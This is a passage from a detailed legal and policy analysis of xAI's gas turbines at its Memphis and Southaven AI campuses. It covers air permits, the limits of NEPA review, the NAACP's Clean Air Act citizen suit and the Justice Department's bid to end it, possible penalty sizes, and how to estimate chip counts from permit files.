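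In Mississippi, the same comparison favors the permanent plant. The NAACP's latest estimate for the temporary turbines is more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year. That is almost four times the total that xAI's application gives for all harmful pollutants from the permanent plant. Floodlight described the 41 permanent turbines as additional, while the Mississippi Free Press reported that they would replace the temporary ones. MDEQ's order to retire the temporary turbines by July 2027 supports the Free Press's account, although both sets may run at the same time until then.

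Objectors reply that the regulators approved projects that already existed. According to the appeal, 11 of the 15 turbines in Shelby County's construction permit were already on the site when xAI received the permit. SELC acknowledged that eight turbines of that model were running with suitable controls, although Wittenberg reported that none of the site's turbines had any. For those eight, the permit mainly made existing controls compulsory. In a statement published by SELC (2025), even the NAACP's Abre' Conner welcomed "greater transparency and accountability" for the 15 turbines. The Sierra Club wanted controls on every turbine at the site.

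The objectors have the better argument about timing. The catalysts were available in 2024, and a county that had insisted on a permit before the first turbine ran could have required them from the start. By the time each agency held its hearing, a data center already depended on the power. The regulators had little practical freedom to refuse the permit, because refusal would have meant either shutting down computers worth billions of dollars or leaving dirtier turbines in place.

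### What measurements of the air have found

A permit rests on predicted emissions, but the two sides also cite conflicting evidence about actual air quality. At the December 2025 hearing, xAI's lawyers said that air quality had improved since the turbines arrived. They cited AirNow, a government website of air monitor readings, and a city study that found no dangerous pollutants in Boxtown, Whitehaven or downtown Memphis. According to Particle.news, Southaven residents cited a University of Tennessee study that linked the earlier turbines to more air pollution in Greater Memphis.

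These findings can all be true, because wind can carry a plume away from a city's sampling sites, and pollution can rise without reaching a level that officials call dangerous. AirNow's readings also reflect weather, traffic and other factories in the region, so better readings do not show that the turbines are clean.

Opponents' ozone figures have a similar weakness. In its June 2025 petition, SELC reported that four of the area's five monitors exceeded the federal ozone standard, up from none three years earlier. But ozone forms over hours from the emissions of many sources, and the petition drew on four years of data, mostly from before xAI's first turbines arrived in June 2024. The figures show that Memphis had little room for another large source of NOx, but not that xAI caused the high readings.

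Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, used thermal drone images of Southaven to identify which turbines were hot and found that more than a dozen of the 27 were running. Such images can help rebut a company's claim that its turbines are idle, but they don't measure NOx or formaldehyde.

The NAACP (2026) also cites a study that estimates fine particles from the 41 permanent turbines, which xAI had yet to build, would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year. That estimate would not by itself justify refusing a permit, because the agency has to decide whether the air would exceed a standard, and fine particles can harm people at levels below it.

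Monitors running for months upwind and downwind of the turbines would separate xAI's contribution from background pollution much better. Continuous monitors in the stacks would measure emissions directly. A regulator can require stack monitors as a permit condition, so they are one of the more useful things a commenter can request.

### EPA's proposal to let developers build sooner

On May 11, 2026, EPA proposed redefining "begin actual construction", the point by which a developer needs its major-source permit, so that developers could do more while waiting for the permit. EPA still listed the change as a proposed rule on October 1, so the older definition still applied.

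The idea goes back to September 2025, when EPA answered a request from the chipmaker TSMC to start some work on its Arizona factory before it had a permit. EPA announced then that it wanted to let developers without a permit build the parts of a plant that emit nothing. At an AI campus, that could cover nearly everything except the generators, because the data hall has no exhaust stack.

If a data hall is finished before the permit is decided, a refusal would waste more money, and the layout may leave less room for pollution controls that the regulator later wants. Supporters of building first can argue that an empty building does not pollute and that the developer takes the loss if the permit never comes. Shelby County took roughly half a year to decide on xAI's permit, longer than xAI took to build the first phase of Colossus 1. On that timetable, residents could be commenting on the turbines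 for a data center that was already complete.

The change would give xAI only limited help at Southaven. It could weaken the NAACP's argument about concrete slabs and transformers, but xAI also installed and ran turbines, which emit pollutants.

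## Environmental review: what triggers it and how far it reaches

An environmental review is meant to consider a data center's effects together, including its noise and its impact on water and wildlife, and to compare the project with alternatives. It is broader than an air regulator's review of exhaust or a utility's review of electricity demand. The main federal law on environmental reviews is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions and publish the results before they act, but it does not require them to choose the least harmful option.

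In October 2023, TVA announced an environmental review of a new gas plant in southwest Memphis, and local groups urged it to consider cleaner alternatives. According to TVA's *Allen Aeroderivative Combustion Turbine Project* (2026), the agency completed a full study and then decided to build six gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 200 megawatts. xAI's plant in Southaven has almost nine times that capacity but went through no comparable federal study, apparently because no federal agency had to approve it.

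NEPA has three levels of review:

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect. The agency checks for unusual circumstances and otherwise needs no study.
- An environmental assessment is a shorter study, for actions whose effects are probably not significant or are unknown. The agency has one year to finish it.
- An environmental impact statement is the full study, for actions likely to have significant effects. The agency has two years. Wedeking (2025), in *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast*, quotes the required contents, which include "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" and a reasonable range of alternatives.

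Since July 2025, a developer has been able to halve both deadlines by paying 125% of the study's expected cost. But even a one-year impact statement would take about three times as long as xAI took to build the first phase of Colossus 1.

### Why a private campus may never trigger NEPA

NEPA applies to federal decisions, so a company that builds on private land with its own money may never need a NEPA review. City zoning votes and state air permits are not federal decisions. Even an air permit from EPA would not trigger NEPA, because in 1974 Congress exempted actions taken under the Clean Air Act.

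A project usually triggers federal environmental review when it needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands, a federal loan, or a lease of federal land. A developer can often avoid all of these by choosing its site carefully. xAI chose a former factory for Colossus 1 and a former power plant site in Southaven. Building on sites like these is less likely to disturb wetlands than building on open land. When a project needs one small federal permit, the agency may review only the part it controls, such as a road across a stream, and not the data center.

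### Did TVA's supply decision require a review?

TVA is a federal agency, so its November 2024 vote to supply Colossus 1 was the most likely trigger for an environmental review. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request* (2024), the letter in which the Memphis coalition questioned TVA's capacity, also argues for a review. Federal rules at the time listed authorizations among the actions that could require one. The lawyers argued that xAI's 150 megawatts would make TVA generate more electricity, some of it at gas plants that run when demand is high, and that TVA therefore had to study the added air pollution and water use before it committed to the supply. The letter put the data center's own water use at roughly 1.3 million gallons a day.

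Sink replied for MLGW that the coalition's other concerns were outside the utility's role, and did not address NEPA. A TVA spokesperson said in a statement published by Local Memphis that the agency carefully reviews each company's proposal and electricity needs. After the vote, Amanda Garcia, the lawyer who had signed the letter, said in a Southern Environmental Law Center press release (2024) that the board had "rubberstamped" the request without studying its effect on local communities.

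TVA's best defense is a categorical exclusion. TVA's list of exclusions, in eCFR's *Appendix A to Subpart C of Part 1318*, includes "Contracts or agreements for the sale, purchase, or interchange of electricity." Another exclusion covers new power lines up to about 10 miles long and substations that disturb no more than about 10 acres, so the equipment for a new connection may not need a study either.

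The exclusion for electricity contracts may once have been narrower. TVA's *Proposed Categorical Exclusions Supporting Documentation*, which accompanied a 2017 proposal to revise the list, combines old and proposed wording in one table. The table's entry for electricity contracts limits the exclusion to deals "not resulting in the construction and operation of new generating facilities". The current list has no such limit. If it did, the Memphis groups could have argued that xAI's contract fell outside the exclusion because TVA would need new plants. TVA could have answered that no single 150-megawatt customer causes it to build one. But several contracts can together require a new plant even if none does alone, and the Southern Environmental Law Center says TVA approved nearly 500 megawatts of new industrial load at its August 2024 meeting.

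It is unclear whether TVA relied on this exclusion for xAI. TVA's *Procedures for Implementing the National Environmental Policy Act* (2020) describes an exclusion as "a form of NEPA compliance, and not an exemption", and allows but does not require the agency to notify the public before using one. Outsiders can request the paperwork under the Freedom of Information Act. One organization obtained several thousand records on almost 700 earlier TVA reviews that way.

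TVA could also argue that a study could not have changed its decision because its duty to serve left it no choice. This argument is weaker than the exclusion because TVA did set conditions. LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) quotes Lyash as saying that xAI had committed to install batteries and be able to cut its load within 30 minutes of a request. If TVA could require that, it could probably also have set conditions to reduce pollution, and a study might have helped it choose them.

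The groups' argument would be harder to make now. The lawyers relied on government-wide NEPA rules from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. The council rescinded those rules in April 2025, according to TVA's *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2026). TVA's own new rules, in eCFR's *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, exclude effects that would occur anyway or "that would need to be initiated by a third party".

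These rules were in force when TVA approved the large connection for Colossus 2 in August 2026. The campus was already running on its own turbines by then, so TVA could argue that most of the campus's effects would occur with or without the connection. A year earlier, MLGW's chief executive had said that TVA might not supply xAI with much power (Hardiman, 2025, *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*). A lawsuit over the 2026 vote would probably fail, though one over the 2024 vote would have had a plausible argument.

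### Metropolitan Edison: how closely an effect must follow

Once a review is required, the agency must decide which effects to study. *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After an accident damaged one reactor in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide whether the undamaged reactor beside it could restart. Residents argued that the commission had to study the psychological harm they would suffer from fear of another accident.

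The Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that NEPA can cover health, including psychological health, but only if there is "a reasonably close causal relationship" between the harm and a change in the physical environment. The residents' distress would come from perceiving a risk, and a risk has not yet changed anything physical. The Court compared this requirement to proximate cause, the rule in injury law that a person is not liable for every distant consequence of an act.

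Even a severe harm is not an environmental effect if the physical connection is missing. The Court gave the example of federal rules so strict that many hospitals closed and patients died. Those deaths would not be environmental effects. In a footnote, however, the Court distinguished fear of an accident from the damage an accident would cause. The commission had studied the possible effects of several reactor accidents, and the Court called a case about such effects "an entirely different case".

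### Seven County: deference and separate projects

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board prepared an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court still rejected the statement, mainly because the Board had not sufficiently considered the extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railroad could lead to.

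The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, which Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reproduces in part, held that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on what a study covers and in how much detail. It also held that an agency need not study the effects of projects separate from the one it is approving. The railroad's own pollution could still count even if it drifted far away, but the board did not have to study the wells and refineries, because they were other companies' projects and it did not regulate them.

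Three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds, focusing on the board's lack of authority to reject the railroad because of what others would do with the oil. In KSJD's *Supreme Court limits environmental reviews of infrastructure projects* (2025), Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus said the majority had created a categorical rule against considering such upstream and downstream effects, which had "not been the NEPA law for 50 years".

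Opponents who find a serious gap in a study may still be unable to stop the project. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court can send a faulty study back to the agency without canceling the approval in the meantime.

### Must a review consider the AI models?

Suppose that TVA had prepared a full impact statement for the Colossus 2 connection, and a group asked it to include the dangers of the AI models trained there. Five links connect TVA's decision to that harm:

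1. **TVA supplies electricity and the campus uses it.** The study should cover new power lines and pollution from TVA's own plants. The campus's noise and water use have a weaker claim, because a private company causes them.
2. **The developer trains a model.** Training uses power and produces heat, which the first link already covers. The finished model is a computer file, and creating it makes no further change to the physical environment. TVA also has no say in what the chips compute.
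3. **The developer releases the model.** This is a separate decision, perhaps months later, and the model may run in other data centers. It resembles the refineries in *Seven County*, which would have used the railroad's oil but were not part of the railroad.
4. **Someone misuses the model, or it behaves in a way the developer did not intend.** When TVA votes, this is only a possibility. Under *Metropolitan Edison*, neighbors' fear of it does not count. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about deliberate attacks: the Ninth Circuit required nuclear regulators to consider a terrorist attack on a fuel storage site in 2006, and the Third Circuit rejected a similar demand in 2009. Both cases concerned attacks on the licensed facility itself.
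5. **People or the environment suffer harm.** Fraud and lost jobs would not count by themselves because they are not changes to the physical environment. A chemical spill after an AI-assisted cyberattack would be one.

The answer is almost certainly no. The chain is weakest at the third and fourth links, which depend on decisions that TVA neither makes nor regulates. A reactor accident happens at a plant that the commission licenses and can order to be made safer, but TVA has no similar authority over an AI model. This difference would weaken an argument, based on the *Metropolitan Edison* footnote, that agencies should study unlikely disasters from AI because they study unlikely disasters at nuclear plants.

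Accidents that start at the campus are easier to include in the review. A fire in the Memphis hub's batteries, for example, would release smoke into nearby neighborhoods. An agency could also choose to discuss AI risks, and a court might defer to that choice, but the group could not force the agency to discuss them.

### State review laws

About a third of the states have their own general version of NEPA. California and New York do, but Tennessee and Mississippi do not.

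| State | What triggers a review | What the agency must do about harm |
|---|---|---|
| California | A state or local agency carries out, funds or approves a project, and has discretion over it | Adopt feasible ways to reduce significant harm. It may accept the remaining harm if it finds that the benefits outweigh it |
| New York | A state or local agency carries out, funds or approves an action, and has discretion over it | Avoid or minimize harm as far as practicable, taking economic and social needs into account |
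| Tennessee and Mississippi | No general review law | Apply the rules for each separate permit |

California's and New York's laws cover private campuses that NEPA does not, because a local rezoning is enough to trigger them. They also go further than NEPA by requiring agencies to reduce harm where they reasonably can. But a project that needs only by-right approvals can avoid review under these laws too. If a California city had zoned an old factory as Memphis did, and the building permit involved no discretion, converting it to a data center might need no review.

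The power supply would be harder to exempt. In California, a gas-fired plant of 50 megawatts or more generally needs approval from the state's Energy Commission, which conducts an environmental review. Colossus 1 had 421 megawatts of turbines, well above that threshold. But state law defines such a plant as "stationary or floating", so a developer with turbines on trailers might again argue that they were mobile.

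Neither law would make AI risk much easier to include in a review, because both define the environment mainly as physical conditions. New York's definition also covers neighborhood character.

In Mississippi, the closest substitute for an environmental review is the federal-standard air permit. The Clean Air Act requires a chance for a public hearing on a major source's effect on air quality and on "alternatives thereto". Opponents of the permanent Southaven turbines could therefore ask why xAI did not use grid power or batteries. But that hearing is part of an air permit decision and does not require a study of the data center's water use or noise.

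### The July 2025 order and federal land

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that serve them. The order directed agencies to identify categorical exclusions that could speed up these projects and to work on new exclusions. It also created a presumption that federal money does not trigger NEPA if it pays for less than half of a project.

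In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers added data centers to the examples in its nationwide permit for commercial buildings. A nationwide permit approves a class of small wetland projects in advance. The Corps does the NEPA review once, when it issues the permit, so a data center that destroys no more than half an acre of wetland can usually proceed without its own study. TVA has adopted several of the Energy Department's exclusions, but they cover general work rather than data centers specifically.

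These changes do little for a campus like Colossus, which had few federal approvals to speed up. They matter more to developers who need federal money, permits or land.

The order also directed agencies to make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the Air Force offered land at five bases in October 2025. Leasing federal land requires a federal decision, so a project built there normally falls under NEPA, but it may gain some protection from local zoning.

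As a landlord, the government can also set lease terms that NEPA could not impose. Under President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, developers on federal sites would have had to help evaluate the national security risks of models developed there as a condition of their leases. Trump's order revoked it.

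## Who can enforce the rules when regulators do not

Mississippi's regulators told xAI that its temporary turbines at Southaven needed no air permit, so they were not going to penalize the company for running without one. EPA could have overruled them. It can order a company to comply with a state implementation plan, impose a penalty or go to court. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that EPA can even stop construction of a plant that a state has approved. EPA has used none of these powers at Southaven.

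The Clean Air Act also lets private parties enforce it through citizen suits, which are lawsuits against alleged violators. Congress created this right in 1970, and most major federal environmental laws now have a version of it. Any "person" can sue, and the Act defines the term to include cities and states. Memphis has no say over a Mississippi permit, but it could bring its own suit over the Southaven turbines.

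### How a citizen suit works

1. The plaintiff sends a notice of the alleged violation to the company, the state and EPA, then waits 60 days. A suit over building a major source without a permit does not require this wait, but a suit over emission standards does.
2. The plaintiff files a complaint in federal court and sends copies to EPA and the US attorney general. If EPA or the state has already sued over the same violation and is "diligently prosecuting" its case, it can block a private suit over emission standards.
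3. The plaintiff shows standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and the court could remedy.
4. The plaintiff may ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the activity while the case continues.
5. If the court finds a violation, it can order the company to comply, impose civil penalties, or both. The penalties go to the US Treasury, except that the court may direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit health or the environment. Plaintiffs receive no damages, though the court can make the company pay their legal costs.
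6. The federal government may intervene, or join the case, at any time. It must also have a chance to review any settlement.

The notice period gives a government time to act first. In 2025 a Texas conservation group gave notice under the Clean Water Act that it would sue over microplastics near Seadrift. Texas then opened an investigation and sued before the group could, according to Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court*. Mississippi could have tried to block the NAACP's suit in the same way, but only by taking xAI to court and pursuing the case seriously.

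Plaintiffs do not have to prove that the pollution made anyone ill. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people had stopped using a South Carolina river because they reasonably feared a company's discharges into it. The Supreme Court held that this was enough of an injury to sue, and that penalties paid to the Treasury could remedy it by discouraging the company from polluting again.

The NAACP wrote its complaint against xAI to fit that rule. One member, a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines, worries about lung disease and wears earplugs at night. A couple who live about five and a half miles away use their garden gazebo less and invite relatives over less often. One of them has been hospitalized for breathing problems. The complaint states that these members would worry less and spend more time outdoors if the plant cut its pollution.

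### The plant more than doubled during the dispute

The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026 and sued 60 days later, on April 14. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that xAI kept adding turbines instead of dealing with the permit violations, according to Law360's *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People et al v. X.AI* (2026).

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), the state's July settlement with xAI's affiliate MZX Tech, lists each turbine's arrival date. The turbine counts in the table are based on those dates. The capacities are the manufacturers' ratings, which are somewhat higher than the turbines' expected output at Southaven.

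| Date in 2026 | Event | Turbines on site | Rated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 13 | Notice | 27 | 576 MW |
| April 14 | Complaint | 37 | 876 MW |
| May 6 | Request for an injunction | 54 | 1,346 MW |
| June 15 | Justice Department's motion to dismiss | 60 | 1,506 MW |
| July 15 | Last turbines arrive | 69 | 1,776 MW |
| August 31 | First removals complete | 58 | 1,486 MW |

Opponents usually relied on outdated turbine counts. The complaint concerned 27 turbines when 37 were on the site, and the NAACP's May brief estimated emissions from 33 when there were 54. A count of 46 that circulated in May was out of date by May 2. *SpaceX adds more turbines as court fight continues* (Hardiman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in June that xAI had added 24 more. That brought their count to 57, which was still slightly too low.

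xAI added 32 turbines after the NAACP sued, 15 of them after the request for an injunction. A lawsuit alone does not require a defendant to stop, so the company can continue at its own legal risk until a judge grants an injunction.

Judge Brown scheduled a hearing on the injunction request for August 24. It is unclear whether that hearing took place, and neither of her main October rulings decided the request. xAI had removed 11 turbines by August 31, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (2026), but the state's order already required xAI to remove them that month. The next removals are due on December 17, 2026, and 42 turbines may stay into 2027.

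### What the state's order changed

In the July 30 order, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality agreed that xAI had not violated the state's air permitting rules and would not violate them if it met the removal schedule. xAI can use that statement in its defense.

In return, xAI accepted duties that the state had not imposed in its 2025 letter. It may not bring in more temporary turbines after July 15, must report removals every two weeks, and must keep using each turbine's existing pollution controls. For the 14 turbines with catalytic controls, it must test emissions and continuously monitor temperature and pressure. If a turbine does not meet these conditions, it loses its "mobile source" status and needs a permit. The state agreed to these terms less than four weeks before the scheduled injunction hearing, so the lawsuit may have helped produce them, although the order does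 not mention the suit.

xAI could argue that the order makes the lawsuit unnecessary. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit, ended a citizen suit against the city of Dallas because EPA had since brought the city into compliance. But Mississippi's order lets xAI keep running without permits, and permits are what the NAACP says the law requires. The order is also not a lawsuit, so it does not count as diligent prosecution.

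### The Justice Department's argument for ending the suit

On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, which asked Brown to let the United States join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond points out in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* that the department was not trying to litigate the permit question.

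Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president. The department argued that this power includes deciding not to enforce a law in a particular case, and that a private group takes over that decision when it seeks penalties for the Treasury against the government's wishes. The department accepted that Congress may let people sue under civil rights or antitrust law, because those plaintiffs usually recover something for themselves, such as back pay.

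NAACP members also have a personal stake in the suit, since an injunction could reduce the pollution they breathe. The department replied that the request for an injunction could not prevent dismissal, because a right to dismiss would cover the whole case.

It then argued that the Clean Air Act itself gives the government the leading role, because citizens must notify officials, let them intervene and give way to a government lawsuit. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court described citizen suits as a supplement to government enforcement. The Court gave an example in which EPA gives up penalties if a violator agrees to install expensive equipment that the law does not require. If citizens could later sue for those penalties, EPA would find such bargains harder to make.

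The comparison with Southaven is weak because the motion described no such bargain between the federal government and xAI. The plaintiffs think citizen suits are most needed when officials do nothing. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls them "an essential backstop". The department answered that it had considered enforcement and decided against it, and so had not neglected its duty. But if a deliberate refusal is enough to end a case, citizens could enforce the Act only when the government does not object.

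The department then argued that its right to intervene also let it dismiss the NAACP's claims without the NAACP's consent or the judge's approval. Someone who intervenes by right becomes a full party, and federal court rules let a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment, neither of which xAI had done.

This step has the least support in the Act's wording. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, expressly lets the government dismiss private suits. The Clean Air Act has no such clause. It provides for the government to displace a citizen suit by bringing its own. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the department was using the right to intervene to keep courts from hearing suits the department disliked.

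The department argued that this route would raise a constitutional problem by forcing the president to prosecute a case he did not want. It urged Brown to avoid the problem by reading a right to dismiss into the Act. Courts sometimes choose between two plausible readings of a law to avoid such problems, but the department first had to show that its reading was plausible.

### Grok's military use

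The Justice Department cited national security as one reason for its decision. It attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Justice Department quotes him as describing Grok as one of four leading commercial models that can support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on classified networks. He credited the government version of Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury.

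Stanley argues that losing the turbines could harm military operations, because they power the data centers xAI needs to run and improve Grok, and the military depends on Grok. In October xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, added that a shutdown would immediately disrupt the state's economy.

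The weak point in the department's argument is the connection between the turbines and the military. Running a finished model for one customer usually takes far less computing power than a campus of this size provides, and the department did not specify in its motion how much of Southaven's electricity the military's work needs. SpaceX also rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to other companies. If an injunction reduced the power supply, SpaceX might be able to protect the military's share by cutting other uses first, if its contracts allow. Stanley's concern about future versions of Grok is harder to dismiss, because training a new model can take a large part of a campus's computing power.

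The department argued that a court could not review its reasons for dismissing a case, and it did not ask Brown to weigh any of this. The same argument would have applied if its reason had been jobs or energy prices.

The military argument could matter more if Brown considers an injunction. She would have to weigh the NAACP's chances of winning, the harm to each side and the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that environmental groups had won on the Navy's use of sonar off California, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to whales and to the people who studied and watched them. The comparison is imperfect because xAI is a private supplier and the NAACP alleges harm to human health. Brown could limit an injunction to some of the turbines or phase it in, which would leave power for military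 work.

Any AI developer with important military customers could make the same argument about its power supply. As more agencies come to depend on a model, a court may become less willing to shut off the power it runs on.

### The October rulings

Before Brown had decided its motion, the government asked the Fifth Circuit to pause her case. xAI supported the request. The appeals court refused because Brown had not yet ruled, Earthjustice reported. It therefore did not decide whether the government could dismiss a citizen suit.

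On October 19, Brown let the United States join the case but did not let it end the NAACP's suit. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Clean Air Act that would give the government the right to do so, and wrote that she did not share the government's constitutional doubts.

Four days later, the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same case. It asked the court to declare that the Justice Department can end the lawsuit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the government had to file a pleading to join the case and that the court had told it to do so. The government used that pleading to repeat the argument Brown had just rejected.

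On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources and that the NAACP had statutory standing, meaning that the Clean Air Act allows its suit. She also held that citizen suits do not violate Article II. Stan quotes her reasoning that people who sue in their own name over their own injuries "are not exercising the federal government's executive power". Bot Mutiny reported that she rejected a related objection under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private parties.

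Neither ruling decided whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP still has to prove its claims, and Brown has not ordered xAI to pay a penalty or stop the turbines.

### Why an appeal could change the result

Brown had to follow *Laidlaw*, which held that penalties paid to the Treasury can help the plaintiffs. The Justice Department acknowledged this but reserved the right to argue on appeal that the Supreme Court got *Laidlaw* wrong. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in *Laidlaw*, partly because he thought private plaintiffs were taking over the government's enforcement work. Environmental law professor Richard Lazarus told Fortune (2026) that the Court is now "more like Scalia's court" than it was during his lifetime.

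The Fifth Circuit is also divided. In December 2024 it upheld a penalty against ExxonMobil in a Clean Air Act citizen suit. Seven judges rejected the argument that the suit intruded on the president's powers, while eight joined a dissent warning that citizen suits could do so. One of the seven judges' three reasons was that the federal government supported the suit. The government opposes the suit against xAI, so xAI has a better argument than ExxonMobil had.

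A win for the government would affect more than data centers, because the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the main hazardous-waste law have similar citizen-suit provisions. Beveridge & Diamond expects the argument could limit suits under other statutes too. A developer with the president's support could then ignore a federal permit requirement with little risk of a citizen suit, at least until a new administration took office.

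If Brown's rulings stand, regulators' approval will protect developers less. Greenberg Traurig notes that a ruling for the plaintiffs would confirm that private enforcement can continue even after a state agency has given its approval. A developer would then have to judge for itself whether an exemption was lawful, and its lenders and insurers might also want to check.

### How large a penalty could be

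The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, the maximum under the Clean Air Act after adjustment for inflation. For one continuous violation, a year costs:

$124,426 × 365 = $45.4 million

SuperTalk Mississippi, a radio network, puts xAI's DeSoto County data center at $20 billion. The table compares the maximum penalty with that figure under different ways of counting violations.

| What the court counts | Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion |
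|---|---|---|
| One continuous violation for a year | $45 million | 0.23% |
| Three violations for a year, one for each set of rules in the complaint | $136 million | 0.68% |
| 27 turbines separately for a year | $1.2 billion | 6.1% |
| All 69 turbines separately, from each one's arrival to its retirement date | $3.3 billion | 16% |

The last row counts a violation for each of its 26,354 turbine-days, although some turbines may not have started running on the day they arrived.

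The Act allows a penalty "per day for each violation" but does not define each machine as a separate violation. The number of violations depends on which rule the company broke. A major-source permit covers the whole plant, so counting a permit violation 27 times, once for each turbine, would be hard to justify. Some other rules, such as the emission limits and monitoring duties for hazardous pollutants, apply to individual turbines, so a court could count violations of those rules turbine by turbine.

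The complaint relies on three sets of rules: Mississippi's plan, the major-source program and the hazardous-pollutant standards, so the law probably allows more than $45 million. The $1.2 billion figure is possible only if the NAACP proves that every turbine broke a rule that applies to it individually, on every day of the year. Brown has not decided how to count violations.

These are also maximums, and a judge must consider the company's size, its good faith, the seriousness and length of the violation, and how much the company gained by breaking the law. MDEQ's letter did not block the suit, but xAI could use it as evidence of good faith. The ExxonMobil case, over years of excess emissions from a huge refinery and chemical complex in Texas, brought a $14.25 million penalty. At the maximum rate, one continuous violation at Southaven would reach that amount in less than four months.

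The maximum daily penalty for a single violation would be less than 1% of the roughly $14 million a day that 495 megawatts of computing could earn at Cleanview's rate. Counting 27 turbines as separate violations would raise the maximum to about $3.4 million a day, about a quarter of that revenue. Depending on its other costs, a developer might still decide not to wait for a permit, even if it expected to pay the full penalty.

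An injunction would stop that revenue but may come too late. If appeals last beyond July 14, 2027, no temporary turbines will be left to stop, and the permanent plant already has its permit. The NAACP could still seek penalties, because the Clean Air Act allows suits over repeated past violations.

### The separate noise suit

Residents of the Southaven area have brought a separate federal lawsuit over the plant's noise, which they say has lowered their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The case is a proposed class action, so a judge must agree before the few residents who filed it can represent everyone in a similar position. MLex's *SpaceX argues it doesn't belong in Mississippi lawsuit over noise* reports that SpaceX has asked the court to remove it as a defendant.

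The noise suit avoids much of the constitutional dispute because the residents are suing over damage to their own homes and lives. Any compensation would go to them, not the Treasury, so the suit resembles the private lawsuits that the Justice Department accepts. Their claim doesn't depend on whether the turbines needed air permits, so they could also sue over the permanent turbines.

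## What permit files reveal about a cluster, and what they leave out

Before a regulator can approve a power plant, it has to know how much electricity the plant can generate. An AI campus uses most of its electricity for computing, so a researcher or another government could use the permit files to estimate how many chips the developer could run there. At Southaven, opponents used the files to measure pollution.

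### From megawatts to chips

Only part of a campus's electricity is IT power, meaning power that reaches the computing equipment. Most of the rest runs the cooling. The estimate takes two steps:

IT power = (permitted capacity − spare units) ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists the 41 turbines that Mississippi permitted in March 2026: 17 turbines of 16.5 megawatts each, 16 of 35 megawatts and 8 of 50 megawatts. Their combined capacity is about 1,240 megawatts.

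The number of spare turbines is an assumption. Operators usually install more turbines than they need at any one time, because turbines break down and need maintenance. In the low case below, a fifth of the capacity is kept spare, while in the high case none is, because batteries and the grid could cover a breakdown.

To account for overhead, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a campus's total power by 1.2 if it belongs to a large cloud company such as Google or Amazon, and by 1.4 otherwise. xAI would normally fall in the second group, but its cooling may be better than average, so the high case uses 1.2.

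The figures for power per chip come from SpaceX's IPO filing, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes. One cluster has about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and draws about 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power. Another has 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips and draws 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the figures to 2.18 and 2.28 kilowatts.

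| Step | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted capacity | 1,240 MW | 1,240 MW |
| Less spare units | None | 248 MW |
| Divided by cooling overhead | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| IT power | 1,033 MW | 709 MW |
| Divided by power per chip | 2.18 kW | 2.28 kW |
| Chips | About 470,000 | About 310,000 |

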